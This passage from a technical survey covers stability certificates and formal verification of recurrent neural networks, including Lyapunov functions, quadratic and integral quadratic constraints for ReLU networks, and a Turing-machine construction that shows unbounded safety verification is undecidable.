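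Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training. If the gradient descent step size falls as 1/t and k grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, the full and truncated networks end up making nearly the same predictions. They also found stable systems that violate their bound when the step size falls more slowly.

To measure the effect on accuracy, they trained ordinary networks and then retrained them with a stability constraint, without retuning other settings. For plain networks they kept ‖H‖ below 1. For LSTMs they used their own sufficient conditions for stability, which are strict. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, the absolute values in each row of its recurrent weight matrix must sum to less than 0.01.

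| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

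Enforcing stability barely affected the plain networks, but it made the LSTMs clearly worse at modelling language. Miller and Hardt argue that stability itself does less harm than this gap suggests. They fed the unconstrained LSTMs real text and searched for pairs of hidden states that stay far apart. Over about 80 characters or 100 words, even the worst pairs they found moved closer together. This suggests that the sufficient conditions, more than forgetting itself, caused the loss. But a search over real text proves nothing about other inputs, so a verifier cannot use it as a certificate.

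### What fast forgetting costs

Miller and Hardt themselves state the main objection, that stable models "cannot have long-term memory". Suppose a network must report, at the end of a sequence, which of two symbols came first. Contraction brings the two possible states closer at every later step, until the output layer cannot reliably separate them. A contraction rate near 1 preserves the difference for longer but enlarges the invariant ball, as the table shows for c = 1.

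| Rate λ | Radius of the invariant ball | Steps until a difference of 2 must be below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. They derived a simpler condition, $\bar\sigma_f + \bar\sigma_i\|U_c\|_\infty < 1$, and penalised violations during training. The resulting LSTM was more accurate than LSTMs and GRUs trained without any stability penalty. However, their condition ensures only that the state stays bounded, not that two runs merge. Gokhale and colleagues report that contracting networks classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with competitive accuracy and fewer parameters, but those networks repeat their update on a single still image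 and need no memory of earlier inputs.

Yoshihara and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the water level in a two-tank system and penalised slow forgetting with increasing strength. The networks recovered faster from a disturbance, but their prediction error rose. The researchers expect this loss of accuracy to become a significant challenge as tasks depend more on long-term memory, and suggest looser conditions as a remedy.

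Looser contraction conditions can recover accuracy lost under a crude test, but they cannot help with a task that needs permanent memory. A network that computes a running total must keep different totals distinct through any number of zero inputs, and no contracting network can do that.

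## Lyapunov functions and quadratic constraints for ReLU networks

Contraction requires two runs with the same inputs to converge. A weaker requirement is that the state returns to 0 from any starting point once the inputs stop. Control theorists prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 when the state is 0, positive for every other state, and smaller after every step. V also provides inductive invariants, because if V never increases, a state that starts in a set of the form V ≤ c stays in it. For ReLU networks, a convex optimisation solver can search for V, and the size of the problem does not depend on the number of time steps.

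### Separating the linear part from the ReLUs

The method first pulls the activation functions out of the network. In the notation of control theory, x is the state, d the external input, v the vector that enters the ReLUs and w the vector that leaves them:

$$x' = A x + B w + B_d d, \qquad v = C x + D w + D_d d, \qquad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$$

The first two equations are linear, and the third is nonlinear. For the plain network with recurrent matrix H and no bias, A and D are 0, B is the identity and C is H. The same form covers a linear machine with a recurrent controller if x holds both the machine's state and the network's memory.

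ReLU satisfies w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. Products of these facts give quadratic constraints, which are quadratic inequalities that hold for every input and output of the activation function. For any two neurons i and j,

$$w_i w_j \ge 0, \quad (w_i - v_i)(w_j - v_j) \ge 0, \quad w_i (w_j - v_j) \ge 0, \quad w_i (w_i - v_i) = 0$$

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine all of these with non-negative weights (the weights on the equalities can have any sign). The result is a single inequality with a symmetric matrix M:

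$$\begin{pmatrix} v\\ w\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} M \begin{pmatrix} v\\ w\end{pmatrix} \ge 0$$

### From "V decreases" to a matrix inequality

Take the leaky accumulator without input, x' = ReLU(0.5x), and try V(x) = x². Writing w for the next state, we need w² − x² to be negative. This is false for arbitrary x and w, so the proof must use the fact that w comes from a ReLU. Since w(0.5x − w) = 0, adding twice this product changes nothing:

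$$w^2 - x^2 \;=\; w^2 - x^2 + 2w(0.5x - w) \;=\; -(x^2 - xw + w^2)$$

The right-hand side is negative for all x and w except 0, so V decreases.

The general case works the same way. Choose V(x) = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P, set d to 0, and look for P and M such that V(x') − V(x) plus the constraint term is negative for every x and w other than zero. Because the constraint term is never negative for a real ReLU, V must then decrease. In matrix form the condition is

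$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B\\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} C & D\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} M \begin{pmatrix} C & D\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix} \prec 0$$

where ≺ 0 means that the quadratic form of the matrix is negative for every non-zero vector. This is a linear matrix inequality, because the unknowns P and M enter it linearly. Problems of this kind are semidefinite programs, and standard solvers handle them without splitting any ReLUs into cases.

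Once a solver returns P and M, anyone can check the proof by testing whether a few matrices are positive or negative definite. This is much easier than checking a verifier's claim that no counterexample exists. If the solver finds no solution, the result is inconclusive, since the network may have a Lyapunov function of another form.

Non-zero biases weaken the method. The state then settles at a point other than the origin, and V has to measure distance from that point. The differences v − v* and w − w* from the values there still satisfy (w − w*)(v − v* − w + w*) ≥ 0 for each neuron, but w − w* can be negative, so the constraints that rely on positivity no longer apply.

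### Ellipsoids as invariants

Without input, every set V ≤ c is an inductive invariant, because a step from inside the set can only lower V. If P is positive definite, the set is an ellipsoid. The largest value of a linear output qᵀx over it has a formula:

$$\max_{V(x)\le c} q^\top x = \sqrt{c\; q^\top P^{-1} q}$$

The function V = u² + 100v² decreases for the ReLU network with the first matrix from the earlier contraction test, whose rows are (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). If the network starts at u = 3 and v = 0.4, V starts at 25 and never exceeds it. So u never exceeds 5, v never exceeds 0.5, and the output u + 10v never exceeds √50, or about 7.07. The separate bounds on u and v would only limit the output to 10. The output starts at 7, so the bound of 7.07 is nearly the best possible.

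With inputs, V cannot always decrease, since an input can push the network away from rest. A condition that allows for this is

$$V(x') \;\le\; \rho\,V(x) + \gamma^2 |d|^2, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

If |d| never exceeds δ, then the set V ≤ c with c = γ²δ²/(1 − ρ) is an invariant, because ρc + γ²δ² = c. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) writes the version without input as one quadratic inequality. The product ρP is nonlinear when both ρ and P are unknown, so a verifier fixes ρ, solves for P, and repeats with other values of ρ.

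For the leaky accumulator with inputs up to 1, choose V = x², ρ = 0.5 and γ² = 2. The condition holds because

$$0.5x^2 + 2d^2 - (0.5x + d)^2 = (0.5x - d)^2 \ge 0$$

and ReLU never increases a number's size. This gives c = 4, so the state never exceeds 2, the exact limit. The accumulator fails for every quadratic V, because with zero input a positive state never changes.

Much of the control literature bounds the ℓ₂ gain instead. A network that starts at rest has gain at most γ if the sum of its squared outputs is at most γ² times the sum of its squared inputs. Such a bound suits disturbances that die out, but is weak for inputs that continue forever. Over T steps with inputs of size at most 1, the sum of squared inputs can reach T, so the gain limits a single output only to γ√T. The leaky accumulator has gain 2, so after 100 steps this limit is 20, although the output never exceeds 2.

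### A stable network with no quadratic Lyapunov function

The network x' = ReLU(−2x) reaches 0 within two steps from any starting state. A positive state goes to 0 in one step, and a negative state goes to a positive state and then to 0.

| Step | x | x² | x² + 4·ReLU(−x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single state, every quadratic V has the form px², and the step from −1 to 2 multiplies it by four, so no choice of constraints can make a quadratic V work. The function x² + 4·ReLU(−x)² works because it falls from 5x² to 4x² when x is negative and from x² to 0 when x is positive. It is quadratic on each side of 0, with different coefficients.

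*Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) constructs a Lyapunov function V for piecewise-linear closed loops with one equilibrium. V is a ReLU network and is valid on a bounded region. *Hyperlyve* (2026) checks candidates of this kind exactly for continuous-time systems. It finds the largest rate of change of V over time in each region where V's ReLU pattern is fixed and its slope is therefore constant. If that rate is not negative, the state where it occurs proves that V is not a valid Lyapunov function, but not that the system is unstable. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

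A second remedy keeps V quadratic and compares states several steps apart. Vahedi Noori and colleagues call this lifting. For x' = ReLU(−2x), let w₁ and w₂ be the states after one and two steps. Then

$$w_2^2 - x^2 + 4w_1w_2 - 2w_2(w_2 + 2w_1) - \tfrac12 w_1(w_1+2x) \;=\; -w_2^2 - \left(x^2 + w_1x + \tfrac12 w_1^2\right)$$

The third term on the left is non-negative and the last two are zero, so x² decreases over every two steps. The essential constraint is w₁w₂ ≥ 0, which links the ReLU's outputs at different times. A proof that uses only the bounds of 0 and 1 on the ReLU's slope cannot succeed here, because the identity function also satisfies those bounds, and with it the system becomes x' = −2x, which grows without limit.

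Lifting weakens the invariant. For example, the set x² ≤ 1 contains −1, but the next state, 2, is outside it. The state returns to the set after two steps, so a safety proof must also check the states in between.

### All the quadratic constraints of ReLU

The products listed above may not give every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) determine the full set in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*. For a fixed sign pattern of v, v = Sz and w = ½(I + S)z, where S is a diagonal matrix of signs ±1 and z holds the absolute values of v's entries. Substituting both into the constraint gives zᵀM_S z ≥ 0, which must hold for every z with non-negative entries. A matrix with this property is called copositive. A matrix M therefore gives a valid constraint exactly when M_S is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns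 of n neurons.

For a single neuron with input v and a matrix M with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the quadratic constraint holds for negative v exactly when a ≥ 0, and for positive v exactly when a + 2b + c ≥ 0. These two inequalities describe every quadratic constraint on a single ReLU.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that only two functions satisfy the whole set of quadratic constraints, ReLU and its flipped version −ReLU(−v). Quadratic forms cannot distinguish them, because changing the sign of every variable leaves the form unchanged. This does not weaken the analysis of a network without biases, since flipping the ReLU is equivalent to changing the signs of the state and the inputs. It does weaken the analysis if the inputs have a fixed sign.

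The complete set requires a lot of computation. Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The solver instead searches for a sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with non-negative entries. Every such sum is copositive. For up to four neurons, every copositive matrix can be written this way, but for five or more, some cannot. The number of conditions also doubles with each added neuron, from 16 for four neurons to 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty.

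Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested a system with four states and four ReLUs, in which a factor α scales the ReLUs' effect on the rest of the system. They proved stability for α below 0.699 using constraints from the earlier literature, and up to about 1.10 using the complete set. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the smaller set and 22.1 seconds with the complete one, so at this size the extra precision adds little computing time.

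### Constraints that hold only in total

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) extends these inequalities to sums over time. A filter stores the last N values of v and w, and r(k) is the vector of the current and stored values at step k. The constraint is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} r(k)^\top M\, r(k) \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } T$$

Control theorists call this a hard IQC. A soft IQC holds only as T goes to infinity and only for signals of finite energy, whose squares have a finite sum.

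The constraint Σ w(k)·(q(k) − q(k−1)) ≥ 0, with q = v − w, holds for every activation function that passes through 0 and has slopes between 0 and 1, but individual terms of the sum may be negative. For example, if an activation halves its input and the inputs v are 4 and then 2, the outputs w are 2 and then 1. The first term is 2·(2 − 0) = 4 and the second is 1·(1 − 2) = −1. A constraint that had to hold at each step separately could not use this relation.

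The stability proof adds up the changes in V instead of requiring each one to be negative. V now depends on the filter's stored values as well as the state. If the filter starts empty, the sum shows that V never exceeds its starting value, which still limits every reachable state. But V may rise from one step to the next, so the set V ≤ c need not be an inductive invariant.

In *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) derived hard IQCs for one ReLU and showed that these include the classical Zames–Falb family, which covers all activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1. They tested a standard loop with two states and one ReLU, scaled by a gain α. The table shows the largest α for which each method proved stability.

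| Time steps linked | ReLU, lifting | ReLU, IQC | Any slope in [0, 1], IQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.46 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 169.7 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 221.2 | 0.91 |

In the general case, no method can exceed 1.087, because the loop with the identity function becomes unstable at that value. The ReLU results are far higher. In the earlier 2024 paper, lifting needed 12 steps to reach 181.5, and computing time rose only from 4.7 to 5.3 seconds.

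Even 221 is far from the truth, since a short calculation shows that this loop is stable for every α ≥ 0. After the first steps, the input of the ReLU follows

$$v_k = 0.5\,v_{k-1} - \alpha\,(2w_{k-1} + 0.92\,w_{k-2})$$

If $v_{k-1}$ is not positive, then $w_{k-1}$ is 0 and $v_k$ is not positive either, so the ReLU stays off and the loop decays. If $v_{k-1}$ is positive, $v_k$ is at most (0.5 − 2α)$v_{k-1}$, so it is either at most half as large or no longer positive. The certificates therefore stop working at a finite α only because they are loose or the solver has limited precision.

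In March 2026 the same group extended the hard IQCs from one ReLU to many. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, bounded the ℓ₂ gain of a system with four states and two ReLUs:

| Time steps linked | ReLU, lifting | ReLU, IQC | Any slope in [0, 1], IQC | Seconds, ReLU IQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.017 | 4.017 | 14.22 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 3.761 | 1.554 | 1.787 | 0.62 |
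| 3 | 3.410 | 1.300 | 1.698 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2.357 | 1.136 | 1.698 | 1.34 |

The best IQC bound provably never gets worse when the filter stores more steps. The last bound is close to the true gain, which is at least 1 because a single pulse on the first input passes through the first ReLU once, after which both ReLUs stay off.

All of these examples have at most four ReLUs, and the papers call several of them academic. For n neurons and a filter that stores N steps, V has 2nN extra variables. With 100 hidden units and three stored steps, V depends on 700 variables and P has 245,350 free entries, not counting those in M. General-purpose solvers probably cannot solve a problem this large in reasonable time, so networks as large as the 128-unit classifiers that other verifiers handle would need a restricted set of constraints or a special solver.

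### Certificates that hold near a resting point

Some closed loops are stable only near their target state. A neural controller built from tanh units has bounded output, so if the machine it controls is unstable, a large enough disturbance will move the state too far for the controller to bring it back. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to the target.

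The loop x' = 1.2x − tanh(x) shows the difficulty. For all x, tanh(x) lies between the lines through the origin with slopes 0 and 1. A proof that uses only these bounds must also cover a controller that always outputs 0, under which x grows by 20% at each step. For |x| ≤ 4, the lower slope can be raised to tanh(4)/4 ≈ 0.25, so each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.2 and 0.95. V = x² then decreases, and the interval [−4, 4] belongs to the region of attraction. The same argument works for |x| up to almost 5, where 0.2x = tanh(x) and the loop has another equilibrium. Beyond that point, the state diverges.

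Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, turn this reasoning into a general method for a linear machine and a feed-forward controller:

1. Choose a range for the input of each neuron in the first layer, around its value at the resting point.
2. Pass these ranges through the later layers with interval arithmetic, and compute a pair of slopes for each neuron.
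3. Solve the linear matrix inequality with these local slopes, and add the condition that the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 stays within the chosen ranges.

The condition in step 3 uses the formula for the largest linear output over an ellipsoid, with the rows of the first weight matrix in place of q. This condition is needed because the slopes are valid only inside the ranges. Since V decreases inside the ellipsoid, the state never leaves it, and the slopes remain valid. In step 1, choosing wide ranges leaves room for a large ellipsoid but gives looser slopes, and the inequality may then have no solution.

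A second theorem covers machines with uncertain parts, such as unmodelled dynamics or a time delay, which it describes with IQCs. Yin and colleagues apply the method to a nonlinear inverted pendulum and to the steering of a vehicle with an uncertain actuator. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) searches over levels of V for the largest invariant set. For systems whose states stay non-negative, it also gives a test that replaces P with a vector. This test needs less computation but usually certifies a smaller region.

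### Networks that satisfy the certificate by design

So far the network has been fixed, and the solver has looked for P. Training is harder because the weights are also unknown, so the term AᵀPA multiplies unknowns together. Earlier methods found ways around this, but they had to enforce a matrix inequality at every training step, which restricted them to fairly small networks.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, remove the constraint altogether. Their model uses the same linear system with activations in feedback, plus biases, with one notable feature. The matrix D need not be zero, so the activation outputs at a single time step depend on one another:

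$$w = \varphi(D w + C x + D_d d + b)$$

The network has to solve this equation at every step, and w is the equilibrium in the model's name. A solution may not exist or may not be unique. For one ReLU, w = ReLU(0.5w + 1) has the single solution 2, w = ReLU(2w − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1, and w = ReLU(w + 1) has none. A unique solution exists if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

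$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top \Lambda \succ 0$$

which for one neuron means D < 1. If D has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, the network can compute the entries of w one after another, and Revay and colleagues report that this simpler version often works about as well. An ordinary deep network fits this pattern, with its layers stacked in w.

The certificate is an inequality on the difference Δ between two runs with the same inputs. If an activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, each neuron's input v and output w satisfy Δw·(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. Adding multiples of this to the change in V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx gives a matrix inequality that implies contraction. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives a version of the matrix inequality that is linear even when the weights are unknown. The condition for a unique w is a diagonal block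 of this matrix inequality, so it holds whenever the matrix inequality does.

Revay and colleagues then construct a smooth map from unconstrained parameters to the network's weights, so that every choice of parameters gives a network that satisfies the inequality. For example, a linear model x' = ax contracts if |a| < 1, and setting a = θ/√(1 + θ²) ensures this for every real θ, so training can adjust θ freely. For matrices, a related method uses the fact that XXᵀ is positive semidefinite for every X. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network, which has a certificate at every training step. The same construction can impose a chosen limit on how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input.

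The class contains all stable linear systems, all deep feed-forward networks and all previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) studies how to shrink the hidden state of a trained network while preserving contraction and robustness. But every network in the class contracts, so the limits on memory from the previous section apply. A safety proof still has to show that the outputs stay in an acceptable range.

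### Bounding sensitivity with a semidefinite program

The constraint on differences also measures how far an output can move when the inputs change, even for networks that nobody designed to be stable. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the smallest number such that the output changes by at most L times the length of the change in the input. LipSDP, a method for feed-forward networks, bounds L with a semidefinite program, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer adapt it to recurrent networks with tanh. They count the starting state of the network, unrolled over T steps, as an input, because some control methods restart the network at every decision and never leave the period in which the starting state matters. The program looks for the smallest L² such that

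$$|\Delta y_T|^2 - L^2\Big(|\Delta h_0|^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}|\Delta x_t|^2\Big) + \sum_{i,t} \lambda_{i,t}\,\Delta w_{i,t}\,(\Delta v_{i,t} - \Delta w_{i,t}) \;\le\; 0$$

for all differences, where the λ's are non-negative multipliers, one for each neuron and time step. The last sum is never negative, so the output can change by at most L times the length of the combined change in inputs and starting state.

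Each program covers only the last output, so they solve a separate one for each sequence length and take the largest L. Using all the outputs at once would hide some sensitivity. In their example, the inputs at two steps change by 4 and 3, and the outputs change by 5 and 0. The ratio over the whole sequence is 5/5 = 1, but the first output changed by 1.25 times the first input change, the only one that could have affected it.

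Their test used the 100 water-tank networks from the previous section, which they had trained with a penalty that kept the norm of the recurrent matrix below 1. Over sequences of up to 100 steps, the bounds fell at first, as the starting state lost its influence, and levelled off within about ten steps. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower sensitivities than a gradient search did, and the gap grew with sequence length, so random testing makes such networks look safer than they are. Restricting the inputs to [−1, 1] tightened the bounds by only 1.1% on average, probably because it still allows values near 0, where tanh is steepest.

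The looseness at longer lengths comes partly from the constraints, which use only the slopes of the activation function. For ReLU, Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derived the complete set of constraints on differences. On a feed-forward network with three ReLUs, this set lowered the bound on L from 1.2528 to 1.1817, which matches the largest ratio among ten million sampled pairs to four decimals. Computation time rose from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. The set requires 4ⁿ copositivity conditions for n ReLUs, or 64 here. An unrolled network has nT ReLUs and so needs 4ⁿᵀ conditions, which makes the complete set impractical for all but the shortest sequences.

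A Lipschitz constant over a whole sequence also gives loose bounds for changes that occur at every step. For the leaky accumulator, L is about 1.15 at long horizons. A change of 0.01 at each of 100 steps has a Euclidean norm of 0.1, so the Lipschitz bound on the state's change is 0.115, while the contraction argument gives a bound of 0.02 at every horizon. For the accumulator, L is √(T + 1) after T steps.

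## A recurrent network that simulates a computer

Every method so far for verifying a network over unlimited time can return "unknown" for a true property. Tighter bounds remove some of these failures, but nothing can remove them all, because a recurrent ReLU network of fixed size can carry out any computation that a computer can. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in *On the computational power of neural nets* (1995) by building a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

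The network stores the tape's contents in the digits of two hidden units' activations. Each activation represents a stack, a list that can only be read, extended (a push) or shortened (a pop) at its top. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the head, and the right stack holds the head's cell and those to its right. In both, the cell nearest the head is on top. To move the head one cell to the right, the network pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes it onto the left one.

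### A stack of bits in one hidden unit

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), an earlier conference paper, encodes a stack of bits as a fraction in base 4. A 0 becomes the digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point, and an empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0, with the 1 on top, has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

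Their units use the saturated linear function, which clips a number to the range from 0 to 1: sat(z) is 0 for z below 0, z for z between 0 and 1, and 1 for z above 1. With it, every stack operation is a short formula in the stack's value q:

| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 0.8125 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | sat(4q − 2) | sat(1.25) = 1 |
| Test for a non-empty stack | sat(4q) | sat(3.25) = 1 |
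| Pop the top bit a | 4q − 2a − 1 | 3.25 − 2 − 1 = 0.25 |
| Push the bit b | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 | 0.953125 for b = 1 |

The value 0.25 after the pop is the code of a stack that holds a single 0.

The network encodes each stack in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3 so that a continuous function can read the top bit. Stacks with a 0 on top have values between 0.25 and 0.5, and stacks with a 1 on top have values between 0.75 and 1. For a stack with value q, the function sat(4q − 2) gives the top bit, because it rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between the two ranges. Base 2 would leave no such gap. A stack with a single 1 would have the value 0.5, while a 0 followed by many 1s would have a value just below 0.5, and a continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1 between values that can be arbitrarily close.

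*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which implements the construction, uses it to check whether parentheses match. One stack holds the unread text and the other holds the open parentheses that still need a partner. If 1 stands for "(" and 0 for ")", the text "()" is the stack 1, 0:

| Step | Unread text | Unmatched parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8125 | 0 |
| Read "(", push it onto the second stack | 0.25 | 0.75 |
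| Read ")", pop the second stack | 0 | 0 |

Both stacks end up empty, so the parentheses match.

### Choosing an operation without multiplying

The network must also choose between operations. One unit for each internal state of the machine records whether the machine is in that state. From these units and the two top bits, the network computes control bits such as c, which is 1 if the machine should pop a stack and 0 if it should leave the stack alone. Multiplying c by the popped value would work, as in the gates of an LSTM, but these units can only add and clip. Siegelmann and Sontag subtract enough to push the unwanted option below 0, where clipping removes it:

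$$q' = \mathrm{sat}(4q - 2a + 3c - 4) + \mathrm{sat}(q - c)$$

For q = 0.8125 and a = 1, setting c = 0 gives sat(−2.75) + sat(0.8125) = 0.8125, which leaves the stack unchanged. Setting c = 1 gives sat(0.25) + sat(−0.1875) = 0.25, which encodes the popped stack.

The 1992 network takes four time steps to simulate each step of the Turing machine. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, and Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 units are enough to simulate one. The 1995 version needs 886 units and simulates one machine step per time step. The weights of a universal network never change, and the program is part of the starting state.

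### From saturated units to the halting problem

Two ReLUs make one saturated unit, because

$$\mathrm{sat}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$$

For z = 1.25, this gives 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) uses this identity to turn the construction into a plain ReLU network. It replaces each saturated unit with two ReLUs that receive the same sum, except that the second has an extra bias of −1. Wherever the original network used the unit's value, the new one uses the first ReLU's output minus the second's. The universal network then has 2 · 886 = 1,772 hidden units.

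One pair of units signals whether the machine has stopped. The difference between their values is 0 at every step if the machine runs forever, and 1 at step T if it halts after T steps. If the network outputs this difference, its output exceeds 1/2 at some step exactly when the simulated machine halts.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the program halts and stopping if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. A verifier that answered every unbounded question about ReLU networks could serve as H.

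Allowing a small tolerance helps when verifying an LSTM at a fixed horizon, but it does not help here. The network's output is always exactly 0 or 1, so an algorithm whose answer could be off by 0.4 would still decide the halting problem.

### Three other routes to the same result

Chen and colleagues study networks that generate text and assign a probability to every string, and they ask whether any string is more probable than a given limit. Their network can only produce repetitions of one letter, and each letter lets the simulated machine run one more step. Until the machine halts, the network gives a rapidly shrinking probability to ending the string. After it halts, a third neuron starts to grow and eventually outweighs the bias toward continuing. If the machine never halts, every string has a probability below 0.12. If it halts after T steps, a string of about 3T letters has a probability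 of at least 0.25. An algorithm that could answer the question for every network would therefore solve the halting problem. They also show that no algorithm can always tell whether two recurrent networks assign the same probabilities, so a verifier cannot in general confirm that a compressed network behaves like the original.

Bollig's network reads an input string and simulates a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. The network's hidden state stores the probability that the automaton is in each state. Bollig first copies the states so that each copy can be entered on only one letter. A bias of −1 then switches off the copies that do not belong to the current letter, because no probability exceeds 1. A sigmoid output is at least 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts the string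 with at least a chosen probability. Whether such a string exists is known to be undecidable. The difficulty comes from searching over all input strings, whereas the simulated computer has only one possible run.

The 2025 theorem of Hosseini and colleagues concerns agents in a closed loop. Their proof uses an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next observation. The proof cites Chen and colleagues' result on probable strings, but those probabilities come from a softmax, which uses exponentials and so falls outside the theorem's piecewise-linear systems. The halting signal is a more direct basis for the same conclusion.

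Hosseini and colleagues also point out an error in an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory, which Lomuscio also co-authored. That proof built a step function from ReLUs, which is impossible because a step function is discontinuous and any finite combination of ReLUs is continuous. The base-4 code avoids the problem because its units never have to give a correct reading inside the gap. The earlier conclusion can still be proved. If the environment's state stores the 1,772 numbers and a memoryless ReLU network computes their next values as its action, the loop between agent and environment simulates the same computer.

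Stability is undecidable as well. Siegelmann and Sontag note that no algorithm can always tell whether the system x' = sat(Ax + c) ever comes to rest from a given starting state. In 2001, Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can always tell whether every starting state of a saturated linear system converges to 0. This result is harder to prove because the proof must also handle starting states that do not encode a valid stack. It limits the search for Lyapunov functions, since any procedure that certifies only stable systems must miss some stable ones or run forever on some inputs.

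### Finding violations and proving safety

Refuting a safety claim is easier in principle than proving one. Suppose a piecewise-linear network has rational weights, and linear inequalities with rational coefficients describe its allowed inputs and bad outputs. A verifier can then check exactly whether the network can reach a bad output in one time step, then in two, then in three. If the network can ever reach a bad output, it does so after a finite number of steps, so the verifier will eventually find the violation.

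Suppose every safe network had a certificate, a finite text that a program can check, and no unsafe network had one. A verifier could then alternate between unrolling the network for one more step and checking the next text in a list of all possible texts. It would find either a violation or a certificate in finite time, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, every sound system of checkable certificates leaves some safe networks without one.

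This limit applies to all the certificates in the earlier sections. For a ReLU network, consider the sets of states described by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients, joined by "and" and "or". An algorithm can always check whether such a set is an inductive invariant, because it only has to consider one time step. So some safe networks must have no invariant of this kind that proves safety. The set of all reachable states is still an invariant for these networks, but it has no finite description of this form. A program can also check formal proofs in a language such as Lean, so the same limit applies to them if the underlying logic is sound.

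It also follows that no computable function of the network's size always bounds the time of the first violation. If one did, unrolling up to that bound would settle every question. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for text generation. They consider networks whose string probabilities add up to 1, for which an algorithm can find the most probable string by trying strings one after another. Even so, the length of that string outgrows every computable function of the network's size. Their proof relies on the busy beaver numbers, which give the longest time that a halting machine with n states can run.

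### What the result assumes

The construction needs unlimited time, so the result does not apply to bounded questions such as speaker recognition. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that networks in practice usually take one step per input item, while the simulation may need any number of steps. A controller that runs indefinitely, however, has unlimited time.

The network also needs exact arithmetic. Each bit on a stack takes one base-4 digit, or two binary digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so one unit can hold a stack of 26 bits exactly, and the next push may lose the bottom bit. Each pop multiplies any rounding error by 4, so the error is about a million times larger after ten pops. A pop also multiplies the distance between two different stacks with the same top bit by 4, so the network is far from contracting.

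With numbers of fixed width, the network has only finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle. But 1,772 units of 64 bits allow up to 2¹¹³⁴⁰⁸ combinations, too many for a verifier to go through. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that, in a related kind of sequence model, the corresponding question is undecidable even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

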